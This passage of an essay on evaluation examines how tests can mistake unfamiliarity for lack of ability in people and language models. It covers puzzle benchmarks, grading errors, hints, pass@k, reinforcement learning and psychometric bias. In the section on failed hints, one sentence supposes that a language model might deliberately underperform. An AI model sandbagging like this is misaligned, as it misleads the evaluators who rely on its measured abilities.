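A second dispute concerns puzzles whose rules are easy to state but whose solutions can be very long. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on four of them. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, to the third of three pegs. The player moves one disc at a time and may not put a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

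"The Illusion of Thinking" reported that models that reasoned before answering did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but that both kinds failed completely on large ones, however much computing they used. Its title suggests that the models only appeared to think. Critics, including Alex Lawsen, replied that some answers were too long for the models to write, that some puzzles had no solution, and that asking for a program would be a fairer test than asking for a list of moves.

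We can check the first objection with some arithmetic. To move *n* discs, the player has to move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, giving 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2^*n* − 1. Suppose writing a move takes ten tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. The last column shows the chance that the whole list of moves has no errors if a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

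| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model would run out of space at 13 discs, or at 12 if it wrote the moves in both its reasoning and its answer. The critics were therefore right about the largest puzzles. But 10 discs need only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit can't easily explain a failure at that size.

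The last column suggests another explanation, which *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) develops. Small errors add up over a long puzzle, so a model's success rate can collapse even though it is no worse at any single move. This would still be a weakness, since a person with a set of discs can look at the pegs and check each move. But the weakness would be in carrying out a long procedure, which the model may understand perfectly well.

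The second objection is more serious. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that River Crossing has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is less than twice the boat's capacity. With a boat for three, at most five pairs can cross. Some of the Apple researchers' puzzles broke this rule, so no list of moves could have solved them.

When the follow-up study used only solvable puzzles, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a puzzle with that many pairs is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and a boat that size allows a simple routine of taking two pairs across and bringing one back. A hundred pairs take 197 crossings this way, but the solver only has to repeat the same two steps.

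Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs when the follow-up study let them solve it in stages, so that no single answer was very long. The shortest solution for eight discs takes 255 moves, which is well within the limit. With a 1% error rate per move, a model would have only an 8% chance of getting every move right, so occasional slips could explain this failure too.

Accumulated slips can't explain every failure, however. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. If they were right, the model's skill depended on how familiar the puzzle was.

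A few lines of code can print the moves for any number of discs, so asking for a program avoids the problem of length. Lawsen reported that several models could write one for 15 discs. This is good evidence that they knew the method, even if they failed to list all 32,767 moves. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so they may have remembered the program. Asking for code tests whether a model knows a method, and asking for the moves tests whether it can follow one, but neither shows whether it could have invented the method.

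### Right answers marked wrong

Even when a puzzle is solvable and the model solves it, its answer can be marked wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, without hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

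Errors in an older test made a model look much weaker than it was. PHYBench contains physics problems ranging from school level to the Physics Olympiad. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) checked the 100 questions with public solutions. The model had up to five attempts at each question, and the automatic grader rejected all its answers to 56 of them. Of those 56 questions, 13 were faulty or had a faulty official solution, 40 had a correct answer that the grader had rejected, and three were the model's mistakes.

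Graders often make this kind of error when a correct answer can take several forms. A physicist would accept 1 − cos²*x* in place of sin²*x*, but a program that compares formulas piece by piece may not. After the researchers removed the faulty questions and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%.

Marking errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 3% of a test's official answers are wrong. A model that is marked wrong on 40% of the questions did get most of those questions wrong, but a model that answers everything correctly will still be marked wrong on 3%. Checking only the rejected answers creates a bias in the model's favor, because it can miss wrong answers that the grader accepted. A fair audit would also check a sample of the accepted answers.

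## Can hints, practice or training reveal an ability that was already there?

When a test and its marking are sound, a tester can investigate a failure by offering a little help and testing again. If the person now succeeds and the help contained no information about the solution, the solution must have come from the person, so the ability was probably already there. The planet prompt that helped Brazilian adults with syllogisms was help of this kind.

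Most help can do more than reveal an existing ability. A hint may give away part of the answer, and practice may teach the skill that the tester hoped to uncover. Psychologists ran into this problem decades before AI researchers did.

### The general and the tumour

A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The best-known solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

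In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave American students this problem after a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so the general splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time.

In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones for what seemed to be a memory test, then tried the tumour problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, without saying which, and 11 of the 12 found the solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, only three did, and two of those gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups had remembered about three-quarters of the general's story, so memory doesn't explain the difference.

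The hint didn't reveal the solution either. In another experiment, ten students memorised an irrelevant story instead of the one about the general and later got the same hint. One had solved the problem before reading anything, and the hint helped none of the other nine. Among 37 students who read about the general, 43% solved the problem before the hint and 76% had solved it by the end.

Pedone et al. (2001) summarise these and later experiments by Gick and Holyoak, some of which used diagrams instead of stories. About 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% after reading one, and roughly another 50% once they had the hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

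This is strong evidence that people can remember what they need to solve a problem and still not use it. But it doesn't show that the students could have invented the solution, since the story had supplied it. The hint revealed that they could apply a remembered solution to a new problem, which is a much more limited ability than solving such problems unaided.

### Training children to conserve

Researchers who took Piaget's conservation tasks to other countries often found that children succeeded later than in Geneva, and in some places many adults failed too. Changing the participants' role sometimes changed the result. In a 1978 study in Senegal, Irvine tested Wolof speakers, who said that the glass with the higher water level had more. Irvine then asked the same people, as language experts, to explain the Wolof words for resemblance and equivalence. Without having been taught anything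 in between, they explained that the level was "more" but the quantity was the same.

Pierre Dasen, a Swiss psychologist, tried training instead. The Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition (1983) describes the reasoning in its review *Culture and Cognitive Development*. A child answers correctly only if the child has the concept and also applies it. If 60% of the children in a village understand conservation but only half of those apply it in the test, the success rate will be 30%. Training that only gets children to apply what they know should raise the rate to 60% quickly and then have no further effect. Children who lack the concept would need longer. Dasen therefore used the speed of learning as a sign of whether training had revealed an ability or created one.

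In 1979, Dasen, Lavallée and Retschitzki trained many Baoulé children in Ivory Coast. The children improved slowly, so the researchers concluded that they were learning the concept for the first time. What they learned carried over to other tasks that required the same reasoning. In other studies by Dasen's group, children sometimes improved much faster, and sometimes the training didn't fully succeed.

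An earlier study seemed to show the opposite of the Baoulé result. Pinard, Morin and Lefebvre (1973) studied three groups of seven-year-olds who had failed conservation tests: Canadian pupils, schooled Rwandans and unschooled Rwandans. Some children were trained to predict outcomes and make sense of misleading appearances. Trained children in all three groups improved markedly and by the same amount, while untrained children did no better two months later. After a single session, more of the unschooled Rwandans than of the schooled children showed an effect. The Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition takes this as a strong sign of "latent" competence.

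That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The training gave children practice in seeing how one change makes up for another, as when water stands higher because the glass is narrower. Seeing this is a large part of understanding conservation, so the training could have taught the idea. The equal gains show that the Rwandan children learned as readily as the Canadians, but all three groups could have been learning something new.

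Another reason speed is only a rough guide is that an easy idea may take one session to learn, while a child who has understood it for years may need several sessions to believe that an unfamiliar adult wants to hear it. Dasen's later summary, *The cross-cultural study of cognition and cognitive development*, holds both that training can make up for differences in how early children develop a concept and that some children have the competence but can't show it on a test without help.

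### Test, teach, test again

Dynamic testing applies this idea to assessing individuals. The tester gives a child a test, briefly teaches the child how to approach it, and then gives a second version. This measures what the child can do before any teaching, as an ordinary test does, and also how much the child gains from a little teaching.

Dynamic testing needs an untaught comparison group, because people improve just from taking a test twice. If taught children gain 12 points and untaught children gain 5 from the repeat alone, the lesson accounts for only about 7 of the 12 points.

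Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues (2002), in *Assessing intellectual potential in rural Tanzanian school children*, used dynamic testing with pupils who had little experience of such tests. A short lesson changed the children's rank order considerably, so a child's first score was a poor guide to the second. A psychologist who relied on the first test alone would have misidentified the most able or the weakest children. In a later project, *Dynamic Instruction for and Assessment of Developing Expertise in Four Ethnic Groups*, Sternberg's team presented dynamic testing as a fairer and more accurate way to assess ability.

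A change in rank order still has two possible explanations. Some children may already have had the skill and only needed to learn what the test required, while others may have lacked the skill but learned it quickly. Sternberg's team used the phrase "developing expertise", which covers both. The difference may hardly matter to a teacher choosing pupils for a demanding course, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know what the children could do before the lesson.

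### Examples and extra training for language models

AI developers use the word elicitation for trying to get the best performance a system is already capable of. The easiest method is to put worked examples in the prompt. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so what it does with the examples depends on what it learned earlier. When GPT-4 got much better at adding in base 8 after a single worked sum, this therefore suggested that it could already add in that base.

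However, a worked sum shows when to carry a digit as well as how to set out the answer. A tester can separate the two effects by using examples with the same layout but a different, very easy problem. If those help as much as real worked sums, the improvement comes mainly from seeing the format.

Fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model some further training, is a stronger method because it changes the parameters, but the training examples could themselves have supplied the ability. If a model fails at multiplying three-digit numbers, trains on 50 of the 810,000 possible problems and then gets 95% of the others right, it can't have memorised the answers. It probably had most of the method already, although it might have learned a missing step, such as how to line up the columns.

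Zhao and colleagues took the quick recovery of their letter-puzzle models after retraining as a sign of narrow learning, but someone looking for hidden ability might have said that the extra training had revealed it. Zhao's interpretation is more convincing here because the extra training used the same kind of puzzle that the models then solved. Still, neither interpretation is secure without testing the models on another kind of puzzle that appeared in none of their training.

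### One success in many tries

A model usually writes a different answer each time it tries a problem, because the program that runs it picks words partly at random. Researchers can therefore let it try many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call the result pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of tries.

To estimate pass@*k*, they collect *n* attempts at a problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number that are right, *c*. The formula is

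pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no right answer. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and gets two right. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them include only wrong ones. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%, although a single attempt succeeds only 20% of the time. Researchers then average this figure over all the problems in the test.

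A high pass@*k* can show that a model is able to find a solution, but guessing also succeeds with enough tries. If each try has the same chance *p* of being right, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing among four options) | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
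| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% (guessing a whole number from 0 to 999) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who knew no mathematics would therefore "solve" about 63% of the questions by guessing at random 1,000 times on each. A model could guess better by ruling out answers that are obviously too large or too small. Lucky guesses are much less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass several tests. In mathematics, researchers can require correct working as well as a correct answer, but someone then has to check the working.

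### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The pass@*k* measure is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way are much better at mathematics and programming than the base models they started from. The dispute is over whether they have learned to solve new problems or have become more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

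*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, using several model families, several training methods, and tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them when each model had many tries.

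Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one try. After training, it solves six of them every time and the other four never, so its single-try score rises from 10% to 60%. But given nine tries at each problem, the base model would solve about 61% of them, and given 50 tries, over 99%. The trained model would stay at 60%. Training has made the model far more useful on a single try, but it can no longer solve four problems that the base model sometimes could.

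Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the base model limits what a model trained with reinforcement learning can do. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, did introduce new ways of reasoning. This fits the distinction between revealing and teaching, since distillation gives a model examples of how to solve a problem, while reinforcement learning gives it only feedback on whether it succeeded.

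The finding that base models can "already" produce a solution doesn't by itself show that they have the ability to solve the problem, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. Even a program that types random letters could eventually produce any written proof. A solution that appears once in 20 tries is good evidence of some ability, but one that appears once in 10,000 may not be, especially if the answer is a number the model could have guessed. Some of the base models' lead at high *k* could therefore be luck.

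The result also doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can create abilities. The game-playing program AlphaZero started with random moves and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so it won often enough to learn from its wins. A language model that never solves a hard problem has no success to reinforce, so training on that problem teaches it little.

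One remedy is to order the problems so that each stage is only slightly harder than the last. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training with such a curriculum can enable a model to solve problems its base model cannot. It cites one method that reveals part of a worked solution, adjusting how much as training goes on, and another that favours correct solutions the model rarely finds. The first method is partly teaching, because it gives the model information about the solution. The second targets the narrowing in the invented example. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, also reported that much longer training let a small model solve some tasks that its base model failed however often it tried.

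Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that reinforcement learning, as developers commonly used it in early 2025, mostly made existing abilities more reliable. They don't show that longer or better-designed training would have the same limit. The clearest sign of a new ability would be a trained model regularly solving a kind of problem that the base model solves no more often than chance, even over thousands of tries.

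### The same answer in a different place

Training sometimes improves a score without changing the answers much. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined models that scored higher on multiple-choice tests of other subjects after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Developers often take such a gain as evidence of transfer.

A program called an answer extractor usually finds the final answer in a model's text so that it can be marked. In one of Lyu's examples, a question asks for a runner's average speed. The base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model puts B inside a box, mathematical formatting that models often use for final answers. Both are right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong. With this extractor, training appeared to raise accuracy on 500 science questions by 30.6 percentage points. When Lyu used an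 extractor that also accepted plain statements on the same answers, the gain was 9.8 points.

Lyu repeated the comparison with four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's. The difference, 18.5 points, is 82% of the reported gain. That share was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, and 77% when other language models replaced Lyu's extractor in reading the responses.

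These percentages come from comparisons that showed a clear gain, and they don't apply to all reinforcement learning. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained in a different way, almost none of the gain came from the format. On two tests of written mathematics, both the base and the trained models already boxed nearly all their answers, so extractors that checked only the box missed few of them. The study therefore weakens claims that mathematical training had improved these small models in other subjects, but it doesn't account for their progress in mathematics. Shao and colleagues, whom Lyu cites, however, found a related effect in mathematics. On one test, rewarding a model merely for producing a box gave about half the improvement of rewarding right answers.

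Unlike the JSON format, which could interfere with a model's reasoning, the missing box affected only the marking.

### How to tell revealing from teaching

Practice on trivial problems can teach people a format without teaching them the skill being tested. A child who has never seen a matrix puzzle could start with grids in which every cell contains the same picture. These would teach the child that one of the options fills the gap, but nothing about rotation or addition. If the child then did much better on hard puzzles than a child who had spent the time drawing, unfamiliarity with the format must have been part of the problem. Similarly, a model could practise boxing its answers to questions such as 2 + 2.

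When the help has to include real content, the tester can also give it to a comparison learner who certainly lacks the ability. For a child, this might be someone younger, and for a model, a copy from earlier in its training. Suppose both learners score 10% at first, and after 20 examples the one being tested reaches 90% and the comparison learner 15%. The examples can't have been enough to teach the skill from nothing. But the tested learner might just learn faster, so both should also train on something new to them. If they learn that at the same speed, prior ability is the better explanation for the difference.

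The final test should use content that appeared in none of the training. A child who has practised with counters might be tested with water or clay, and a model trained on algebra problems might be given a question about train timetables that needs the same reasoning. Such a test shows how general the ability is after training, and success on it rules out memorised answers. Success doesn't prove that the ability was there before training, because well-taught skills also transfer to new content, as they did among the Baoulé children. The comparison learner helps to show how much of the ability was already there.

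### When the help doesn't work

A hint may fail because it addresses the wrong obstacle, and the familiar pictures on the Kpelle cards may have failed for this reason. So although hints didn't help working children in Delhi, those children may still have known the arithmetic. In one experiment, about a quarter of the students didn't find the solution even after a hint to use the general's story.

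A hint can also lead people to transfer an idea that doesn't fit. Gick and Holyoak asked students to solve the general's problem themselves, then suggested using their ideas on the tumour. Of the 24 who had proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another, ten then proposed spreading the rays out over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour.

A failed hint is stronger evidence that an ability is missing when the hint works for most people who have the ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a child has an ability, and that a hint would work for 70% of children who have it and none who don't. If the hint fails, the chance falls to 0.15/0.65, or 23%. If a second, unrelated hint of the same strength also fails, it falls to 8%. A hint that works for only 20% of children with the ability would lower the chance from 50% to 44% if it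 failed. Failures on ten versions of that hint may add little more evidence, since all ten could fail to address the same obstacle.

A language model might also deliberately perform below its ability, in which case hints meant for a model that is trying may have no effect.

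## How can a test be designed to separate ability from familiarity?

Hints and training help testers explain a failure after it happens. Testers can also plan ahead by giving the same problem in several formats and working out what each pattern of scores would mean. A simple formula helps with this, but it is only an illustration because it treats an ability as something a person either has or lacks.

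Let *k* be the share of people who have the ability, *t* the chance that someone who has it applies it in a given format, and *g* the chance of guessing the right answer. A share *kt* of people use the ability, and everyone else guesses. The expected share of right answers, *P*, is therefore

*P* = *kt* + (1 − *kt*)*g*

Suppose each question has four options, so *g* is 0.25, and people get 80% right in a familiar format and 35% right in an unfamiliar one. Rearranging the formula gives *kt* = (*P* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), which is 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73, in the familiar format and 0.10/0.75, or about 0.13, in the unfamiliar one. If everyone who has the ability applies it in the familiar format, *t* is 1 there and *k* is about 0.73, so about 73% of people have the ability. In the unfamiliar format, *t* is then 0.13/0.73, or about 0.18, so only about 18% of the people who have the ability use it.

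The 35% score alone isn't enough to work this out, because a *kt* of 0.13 fits any *k* from 0.13 to 1. Even with both scores, the answer depends on the assumption that *t* is 1 in the familiar format. If *t* is only 0.8, *k* rises to 0.92 and *t* in the unfamiliar format falls to 0.15. But *k* can't be below 0.73, because *t* can't be more than 1. A good score in a familiar format therefore sets a minimum for how many people have the ability.

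Memorised answers can make that minimum too high. Suppose 30% of the people remember the answers to the familiar questions. The others need to get only 71% right to bring the total to 80%, which lowers *k* from 0.73 to 0.62. The same applies to a language model if *k* stands for the share of questions it can solve, so even the familiar version of a test needs new questions.

The estimate of *t* also depends on *g*, which can be lower in formats where people are drawn to a particular wrong answer, as young children are by a stretched row of counters. If *g* were 0.10 in the unfamiliar format, the same 35% would put *t* at 0.38, about twice the earlier estimate. A tester can estimate *g* by giving the test to people who certainly lack the ability.

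### Crossing groups with formats

A low score in one format may mean that the format is unfamiliar, or that it is harder for everyone. To tell these apart, a tester can give both formats to two groups, each more familiar with a different one, as Serpell did with wire modelling and pencil drawing. If people produce their own answers, the chance of guessing correctly, *g*, is close to zero.

| | *k* | *t* with pencil | *t* with wire | Score with pencil | Score with wire |
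|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 72% | 40% |
| Group B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 30% | 54% |

The scores cross over, as Serpell's did, but the crossover alone doesn't show that more people in group A have the ability. Comparing each group's score in its own best format would show this, since the ratio of those scores, 72 to 54, is the same as the ratio of the shares of people with the ability, 0.8 to 0.6. This comparison works only if the two formats are equally easy for people who know them well.

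Testers can check that with people who know both formats. In *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997) describe researchers who gave bilingual people a questionnaire in both languages. Van de Vijver and Tanzer warn that bilinguals are often better educated than other people. They also warn that taking one version of a mental test can affect answers to the next, so researchers have to allow for the order of the versions.

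Groups used to different formats usually differ in other ways too. A tester can avoid this by assigning practice at random. Half the learners practise one format on trivial problems, and the other half practise the other. Everyone then takes the real test in both formats. With a language model, the two groups can be copies of the same model, which start with the same abilities.

### Keeping the format and removing the reasoning

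A control task has the same format as the test but needs none of the reasoning. For ARC puzzles, the control could be copying a grid unchanged. Suppose a model copies 60% of grids correctly and solves 45% of the puzzles. If it makes copying errors equally often in both tasks, it must have found the answer to about 75% of the puzzles (0.45/0.60). The true figure could be higher, because copying a grid is probably easier than writing one out while applying a rule.

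Adjusting for a control measurement can make a difference between groups disappear. Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe a study in which Poortinga measured skin conductance to compare how reactions to a repeated stimulus faded in Dutch conscripts and illiterate members of Indian tribes. The Indian group reacted more strongly. This could have reflected a difference in how they processed what they noticed, or their skin conductance could have fluctuated more in general, for instance because they were more tense. Poortinga measured these general fluctuations in a control condition and, after adjusting for them, found no difference in how the reactions faded.

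A tester can also move from a familiar format to an unfamiliar one in steps, as Banerjee's team did with imaginary sales. If scores fall sharply at one step, the feature that changed there is the likely obstacle. But the order of the steps can affect the result, because a feature that barely lowers scores alone may lower them a lot when added to two others. Testing every combination avoids this problem but requires many more people. Three features, such as strange objects, drawings instead of real things, and written answers, require 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the test.

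### Checking that people understand

Comprehension checks work best when failing one leads to more explanation. In a study that van de Vijver and Tanzer describe, a computer gave practice exercises to native and migrant children in the Netherlands and repeated them after any mistake. The real test began only when a child had solved them all.

Researchers more often drop anyone who fails a check, which can distort the result. Suppose 40 of 100 people fail the check, and 45 of the other 60 pass the test. The reported success rate is 75%. The rate for the whole group would be 45% if none of the 40 had the ability, and 85% if all of them had it and could have shown it. Researchers should therefore report how many people they dropped.

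People can also fail a check for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to detect. Behavioral Scientist's *Helping Scientists Take Their Research Global* warns against attention checks, questions online researchers use to catch people who aren't reading carefully. In studies outside the West, people often fail them because of the language or because they have rarely taken part in a study.

A check covers only the difficulties that the tester thought of. Hruschka, Munira and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from failures of protocol in cross-cultural research*, describe taking an American-style study to rural Bangladesh. The study measured how much less people value a reward for someone else when that person is socially distant. Only through repeated trials did the researchers discover that their method assumed people were comfortable with number lines and would treat each decision as separate.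 They revised it with local help until it worked both there and with American students.

### Where the bias comes from

Psychologists call a comparison biased when a difference in scores doesn't match a difference in the ability being tested. Van de Vijver and Tanzer classify bias by its source. One type, construct bias, occurs when the groups have different ideas of what the test measures. Super found that people in a farming community in western Kenya counted obedience and knowing one's role in the family as parts of intelligence, along with reasoning and knowledge. A Western intelligence test would leave out much of what they meant by the word.

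Method bias comes from the choice of people, the materials or the way researchers give the test. It usually affects the whole test, so it can look just like a difference in ability. For example, the manual for a matrix test developed in Austria sets a 25-minute limit, which researchers removed when they gave the test to new university students in Austria and Chile. More than 90% of the Austrians finished within 25 minutes, but only 55% of the Chileans did. With unlimited time, the average scores didn't differ significantly. If the researchers had kept the limit, they might have concluded that the Chileans were worse at reasoning.

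Repeating a test can also expose method bias. Van de Vijver and two colleagues gave a short course in finding rules to primary school pupils in the Netherlands, Surinam and Zambia. The Zambian pupils scored considerably higher when retested, even if they hadn't taken the course, which suggests that unfamiliarity had lowered their first scores.

Item bias affects single questions. For example, "What is the capital of Poland?" is a poor measure of general geographical knowledge in an international survey, because it is easier for pupils who live near Poland.

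### Finding biased questions

A group may do worse on a question because its members have less of the ability being tested, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the question is biased. Testers therefore compare people from different groups who have the same total score. If the question is still harder for one group, it shows differential item functioning.

The table below uses invented data to show how this works for two questions in a six-question test. It leaves out people who got none or all of the questions right, because we can't use their scores to identify biased questions. Each row includes 100 people from each group.

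| Total score | Question 2, group A | Question 2, group B | Question 5, group A | Question 5, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 65% | 65% | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 90% | 75% |

At every score, question 2 is equally hard for both groups and question 5 is harder for group B. In the middle row, the odds of getting question 5 right are 50 to 50 in group A and 30 to 70 in group B, so they are 2.3 times as high in group A. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which van de Vijver and Tanzer call the most popular, combines all the rows into one such ratio. When the rows are the same size, the tester multiplies A's right answers by B's wrong answers in each row and adds up the results, then does the same with A's wrong answers and B's right answers. Dividing the first total by the second gives 12,750/5,250, or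 2.4, where 1 would mean no bias.

A biased question can show what kind of experience a test requires. Piswanger gave a matrix test to Austrian students and to Nigerian and Togolese students educated in Arabic. The groups differed most clearly in how hard they found rules that run from left to right, probably because Arabic runs from right to left.

Removing biased questions from a test may leave too few. Nenty and Dinero compared American and Nigerian students on an intelligence test intended to be fair to all cultures. They had to drop 24 of its 46 questions because they were biased or didn't fit the statistical model, and the remaining 22 may not cover the same ability.

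Researchers have found similar problems in translated tests for language models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, analysed the answers of about 100 models. One of their formulas is close to the one at the start of this section:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *c* is the chance of guessing right, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and this number replaces *kt*. When a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, σ is 0.5, so with four options the model has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly.

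Dhar and colleagues ranked 250 school mathematics problems from easiest to hardest in each of 11 languages. The standard deviation of a problem's rank across languages averaged 48.5 places, compared with about 70 if the order had been random. Some problems hardly moved, and others moved almost as far as they could. Part of this variation is noise, because problems of similar difficulty easily swap places. To look for bias, the researchers used the most stable quarter of the problems to adjust for how hard each language was overall, then checked whether any of the other problems were harder or easier than in English. They concluded that the instability came from particular problems rather than from whole languages. A translated test can therefore contain biased questions even if the average score looks reasonable.

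### Which scores can be compared

Scores are fully comparable between groups only if the test has measurement invariance. This requires people with the same ability to have the same spread of likely scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the usual formula for the score *X* on one question:

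*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

The ability is *ξ*, and *ε* is random error. The loading, *λ*, is how much the score rises with each point of ability, and the intercept, *α*, is the average score at an ability of zero.

Suppose *λ* is 1 in two groups, but *α* is 5 in one and 2 in the other. Two people with an ability of 10, one from each group, will then score 15 and 12 on average. If both gain 4 points of ability, both scores rise by 4. Researchers can therefore compare gains between these groups but not average scores. If *λ* were 0.5 in the second group, the same gain would raise the score there by 2, and comparing gains would also be misleading.

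Researchers test for invariance in stages, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which ability | The general structure of the abilities, but not scores |
| Metric | Loadings | Gains, and how strongly abilities are related |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average scores |
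| Strict | Amount of random error | The spread of scores as well |

If a test fails at the configural level, it may not measure the same thing in each group, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, which examines a depression questionnaire. Some tests reach a later level only in part. In *Links Between Child Executive Function and Adjustment*, online executive function tests at three sites reached partial scalar invariance, meaning that some but not all intercepts matched across sites. Scores may still be useful within each group, as Niebaum found with schoolwork in the Kunene study.

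These statistical methods can miss the effect of an unfamiliar format. Suppose the format makes every question harder for everyone in one group, by the equivalent of three points of ability. The group's scores will look exactly as they would if its members had three points less ability. No single question will stand out, and the test could pass every check for invariance, so testers have to change the format to find the problem.

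### Comparing people with machines

Comparisons between people and language models often fail these checks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three models a human personality test. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers didn't group into the five traits that the test measures in people. A standard check of whether answers are consistent could still produce good results.

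Sühr and colleagues compare using such tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which might produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to develop separate tests for AI. However, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that a poor fit may be due to the wrong method rather than a missing trait. Sühr and colleagues' warning also matters less for problems with a right answer. Solving a new physics problem shows that a model can solve that problem, even if its score doesn't measure "intelligence" as a person's might.

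One of Firestone's three rules for a fair comparison is to give machines human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition system mistake one object for another. Elsayed and colleagues added an artificial retina to such systems so that they received images more as people do. To make the modified systems call a cat a dog, the researchers had to add features that also looked dog-like to people, and people who saw the picture briefly called it a dog too. Some of the original difference between people and machines therefore came from the eye, not from how people interpret what they see.

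Another rule is to test people under the same constraints as the machine. Some systems have to choose labels from a fixed list, and they label a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from the same kind of list, people's choices agreed with the machines' more often than expected by chance. This makes the label less strange, but it doesn't show that people and machines see the pattern alike.

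Firestone's remaining rule is to test people and machines with different materials when the same ones would be unfair. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but they suddenly fail once the piece shrinks below a certain size. Machines seemed to get worse gradually when tested on pieces chosen to suit people, but they also failed suddenly when Funke and colleagues chose pieces to suit the machines. This rule needs the most care, since a tester who keeps adjusting the materials could make almost any two systems look alike.

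Some differences remain even when a test follows all three rules. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all did about as well as guessing. People learned one such problem from six examples, while the best network learned almost nothing from a million. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and the shapes were clear to both. Firestone's conclusion that these networks lacked the ability is reasonable, but they were an older type, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

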